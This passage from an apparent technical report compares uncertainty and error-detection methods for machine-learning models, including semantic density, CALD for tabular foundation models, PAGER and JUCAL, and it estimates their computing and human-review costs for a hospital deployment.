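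Performance also depends on how a method uses the extra answers. Semantic density measures how closely the sampled answers cluster in meaning around the answer under review. With Llama-3.1-8B, another method that samples several answers but scores them only by their probabilities reached 0.806, barely better than the sequence probability of a single answer. Semantic density's lead may also depend on the questions. When the test included two other sources of uncertainty, the best of the 16 methods scored 0.788 and sequence probability 0.764, so the gap shrank from 0.076 to 0.024.

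For GPT-4.1, the averages combine very different results across datasets. P(True) scored much higher than semantic entropy on science questions (0.895 against 0.625) but lower on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (0.632 against 0.754). A random forest trained on labelled answers to predict correctness beat both methods on all four datasets, averaging 0.81.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) likewise says that no single measure is reliable across tasks, and argues that asking a model to check its own answer is worthwhile only if this improves on its token probabilities. A user who has those probabilities should probably start with them and add repeated answers only after a test on a few hundred labelled questions. A user without them has little choice but to use repeated answers. The software package *UQLM* offers several scores based on repeated answers. *UQLM*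 (2025) describes these scores as compatible with any language model, but they take longer and require more generated text.

The number of calls can also be one higher than the number of random samples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) evaluates one answer generated without randomness and draws ten random ones to measure agreement, for a total of 11.

### When the answer is a number

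Regression models don't output class probabilities, but a user can still train a second model on the regression model's errors, and a developer can train an ensemble or use PAGER. Someone also has to choose how much error to tolerate.

Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, made that choice explicit. They flag an input when

P(|Y − f(x)| > ε | X = x) > γ

where ε is the largest acceptable error and γ is the chance of exceeding it that the user will tolerate. They prove that if these probabilities are known exactly, no other test catches more failures at the same rate of false alarms.

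The choice of error tolerance ε can change which case looks riskier. Suppose patient A's predicted hospital stay is 3 days from the true mean, and stays for similar patients have a standard deviation of 2 days. Patient B's prediction matches the true mean, but the standard deviation is 3.6 days. The expected squared error is about 13 for both, so a hospital that ranks patients by it would treat them as equally risky. If stays follow a bell curve, A's prediction is more likely to be off by more than 4 days (31% versus 27%), but B's is more likely to be off by more than 7 days (about 5% versus 2%).

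In practice the probabilities are unknown. One of the paper's two baseline methods estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each input, then calculates how often the prediction would be off by more than ε. This method doesn't need access to the predictor during training, so a team can build it and the predictor at the same time. The other baseline estimates the distribution of the predictor's errors directly, so the predictor must be trained first. This second baseline should also be trained on cases outside the predictor's training data, for the same reason as DEUP.

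Altieri and colleagues' own score is the average difference between the predictor's errors on two hypothetical cases with identical inputs. It depends on how the user measures the difference. With squared differences, the score is twice the variance of the error, so a predictor that is always exactly five days wrong would score zero. They report that their methods detected errors better than the baselines on several regression tasks. They also note that if every input has the same chance of a large error, no detector can use the inputs to pick out the large errors.

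### Adapting detectors to tabular foundation models

Some monitors for distribution shift train extra copies of a classifier to disagree with it. If the copies can easily disagree on new cases while staying accurate on familiar ones, the new cases are probably unfamiliar. This approach doesn't carry over directly to TabPFN and TabICL. Their developers trained each model once, on millions of synthetic datasets, and users apply the same weights to every table, so training another copy is impractical for a hospital.

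In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea in a method called CALD, which changes only the decoder, the last few layers that turn the model's internal representation into a prediction. CALD needs gradients and a small labelled "anchor" set from the familiar population. It fine-tunes the decoder for 50 steps to answer correctly on the anchor set and to contradict the model's original predictions on an unlabelled batch of 128 new cases.

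On familiar cases these goals conflict, so the loss on the anchor set stays high. On unfamiliar cases they interfere less, and the anchor loss falls further. CALD first repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches, then raises an alarm if a new batch's anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of those results. When nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + 1 / (K + 1) = 0.05 + 1/51 ≈ 7%

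where K is the number of familiar batches. This bound doesn't cover shifts that leave accuracy intact. It also doesn't apply to the paper's main results, because the researchers used data with known shifts to choose the learning rate for each dataset. They report that a fixed rate performed similarly on average.

The next table shows the main results averaged over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts from the earlier comparison. GradOrth is an older score that uses gradients without fine-tuning the model.

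| Method | Harmful batches flagged | Harmless batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best balance of the methods they tested. This is plausible for TabICL, where CALD matches softmax on harmful shifts and raises fewer false alarms, but hard to accept for TabPFN, where GradOrth catches about as many harmful shifts as CALD with far fewer false alarms. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's decoder, which is roughly a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to show subtle changes.

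CALD also takes much more computation than softmax, which the model already computes when it predicts. CALD needs 2,500 fine-tuning steps before use and 50 more for each batch. For one million rows, or 7,813 batches, the per-batch steps add up to about 390,000. Fine-tuning changes only the decoder, so an implementation could run the rest of the model once per batch and reuse the result.

### What can be added to a finished model

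PAGER normally requires training the predictor in a special way, but Thiagarajan and colleagues also tested a version that uses less compute. They took an ordinarily trained image network, froze its feature-extraction layers, and trained only a new output head with reference cases. On CIFAR-10 rotation with gaps in the training range, this version did about as well as full PAGER and better than DEUP.

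A hospital could therefore use PAGER with a finished network if it can read the network's features and has labelled training cases. However, the frozen layers in the test had learned from the same dataset as the new head, so the test doesn't show that the method works with features learned from other images. The new head also replaces the original one, so the hospital would have to recheck the accuracy of the network's predictions.

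Training only the head could also reduce the computation needed to run the method. A hospital can compute the new image's features once, store the training images' features, and rerun only the small head for each reference.

An existing ensemble can also be made more useful without access to its members' weights. *JUCAL* needs only their output probabilities and a labelled calibration set. It adjusts one constant for the members' overall confidence and another, c₂, for their disagreement. With the first constant at 1, member m's logits become

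(1 − c₂) × average logits + c₂ × logits of member m

Suppose two networks classify two scans. For the first scan, their logits favor "benign" over "malignant" by margins of 3 and 1. For the second, both margins are 1.6. The average probabilities of "benign" are 0.84 and 0.83, so the benign prediction looks slightly safer for the first scan. If c₂ is 2, the first scan's margins become 4 and 0, and its average probability falls to 0.74. The second scan stays at 0.83 because its two margins are equal. JUCAL can therefore improve the ranking of predictions by confidence, which temperature scaling barely changes.

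In text classification tests, a JUCAL ensemble of five models could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50 on the quality of the probabilities and the size of the prediction sets. It used about a tenth of the computing for each prediction.

### One million predictions

The cost of a method depends mostly on the model it is applied to. For example, a hospital group might run its own image classifier, which takes 100 hours to train on a graphics processor that rents for $3 an hour and, once trained, handles 200 images a second. These figures are invented but not extreme.

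For comparison, OpenAI lists its hosted language model *GPT-6 Astra* at $10 for input and $50 for output. If these prices are per million tokens, as is usual, a 500-token question with a 200-token answer costs 1.5 cents.

In the table, the second model takes a tenth as much compute as the image classifier, both to train and to run. Ten repeated answers from the image classifier are ten runs with dropout. The language model's ensemble consists of five different hosted models at the same price.

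| Method | One-off training, image classifier | One million predictions, image classifier | One million answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | $300 | $4 | $15,000 |
| Five-member ensemble | $1,500 | $21 | $75,000 |
| Ten repeated answers | $300 | $42 | $150,000 |
| Single pass and a small second model | $330 | $5 | $15,000 |

Not counting the cost of labels, the second model adds less than a dollar to the language model's bill if the hospital runs it on its own computers. Ten answers would cost $105,000 instead of $150,000 if the service charged for the question only once. Reasoning can raise all these figures sharply because users also pay for the reasoning tokens. At 2,000 output tokens per answer, a single pass would cost $105,000 and ten separate requests would cost over $1 million.

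PAGER costs more to run than an ensemble but less to train. With 20 references and 100 training cases for Score 1, it needs 120 passes per image, or about $500 for a million images.

More computation doesn't always mean a longer wait. Five networks take about as long as one if each has its own processor, but a single processor has to run them in turn. Ten requests to a language model can run at the same time, but the user waits for the slowest. If one answer in ten takes longer than 10 seconds, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent answers will take that long. A small second model adds a few milliseconds, and a probe that runs before the model answers can save time if hard questions are sent straight to a better model.

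Human review costs far more than any of the image classifier's computing. If the hospital flags 20% of a million cases and each takes two minutes to review, its staff need about 6,700 hours. At $60 an hour, that is $400,000, or $2 per flagged case. The ensemble costs $1,217 more to train and use, which it would recover if it saved 609 reviews without letting more errors through.

For the language model, generating ten answers instead of one costs $135,000 more. Recovering that cost would require 67,500 fewer reviews, which means cutting the flagged share from 20% to about 13% without increasing errors among the accepted answers. The GPT-4.1 and medical-image results make that reduction doubtful for some tasks, but the Llama results make it more plausible for others.

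The hospital could score all the first answers with a second model, accept the clearly safe ones, send the clearly doubtful ones to staff, and request nine more answers only for the cases in between. If those were 30% of cases, the extra answers would cost $40,500 instead of $135,000, and the other 70% would have almost no added delay.
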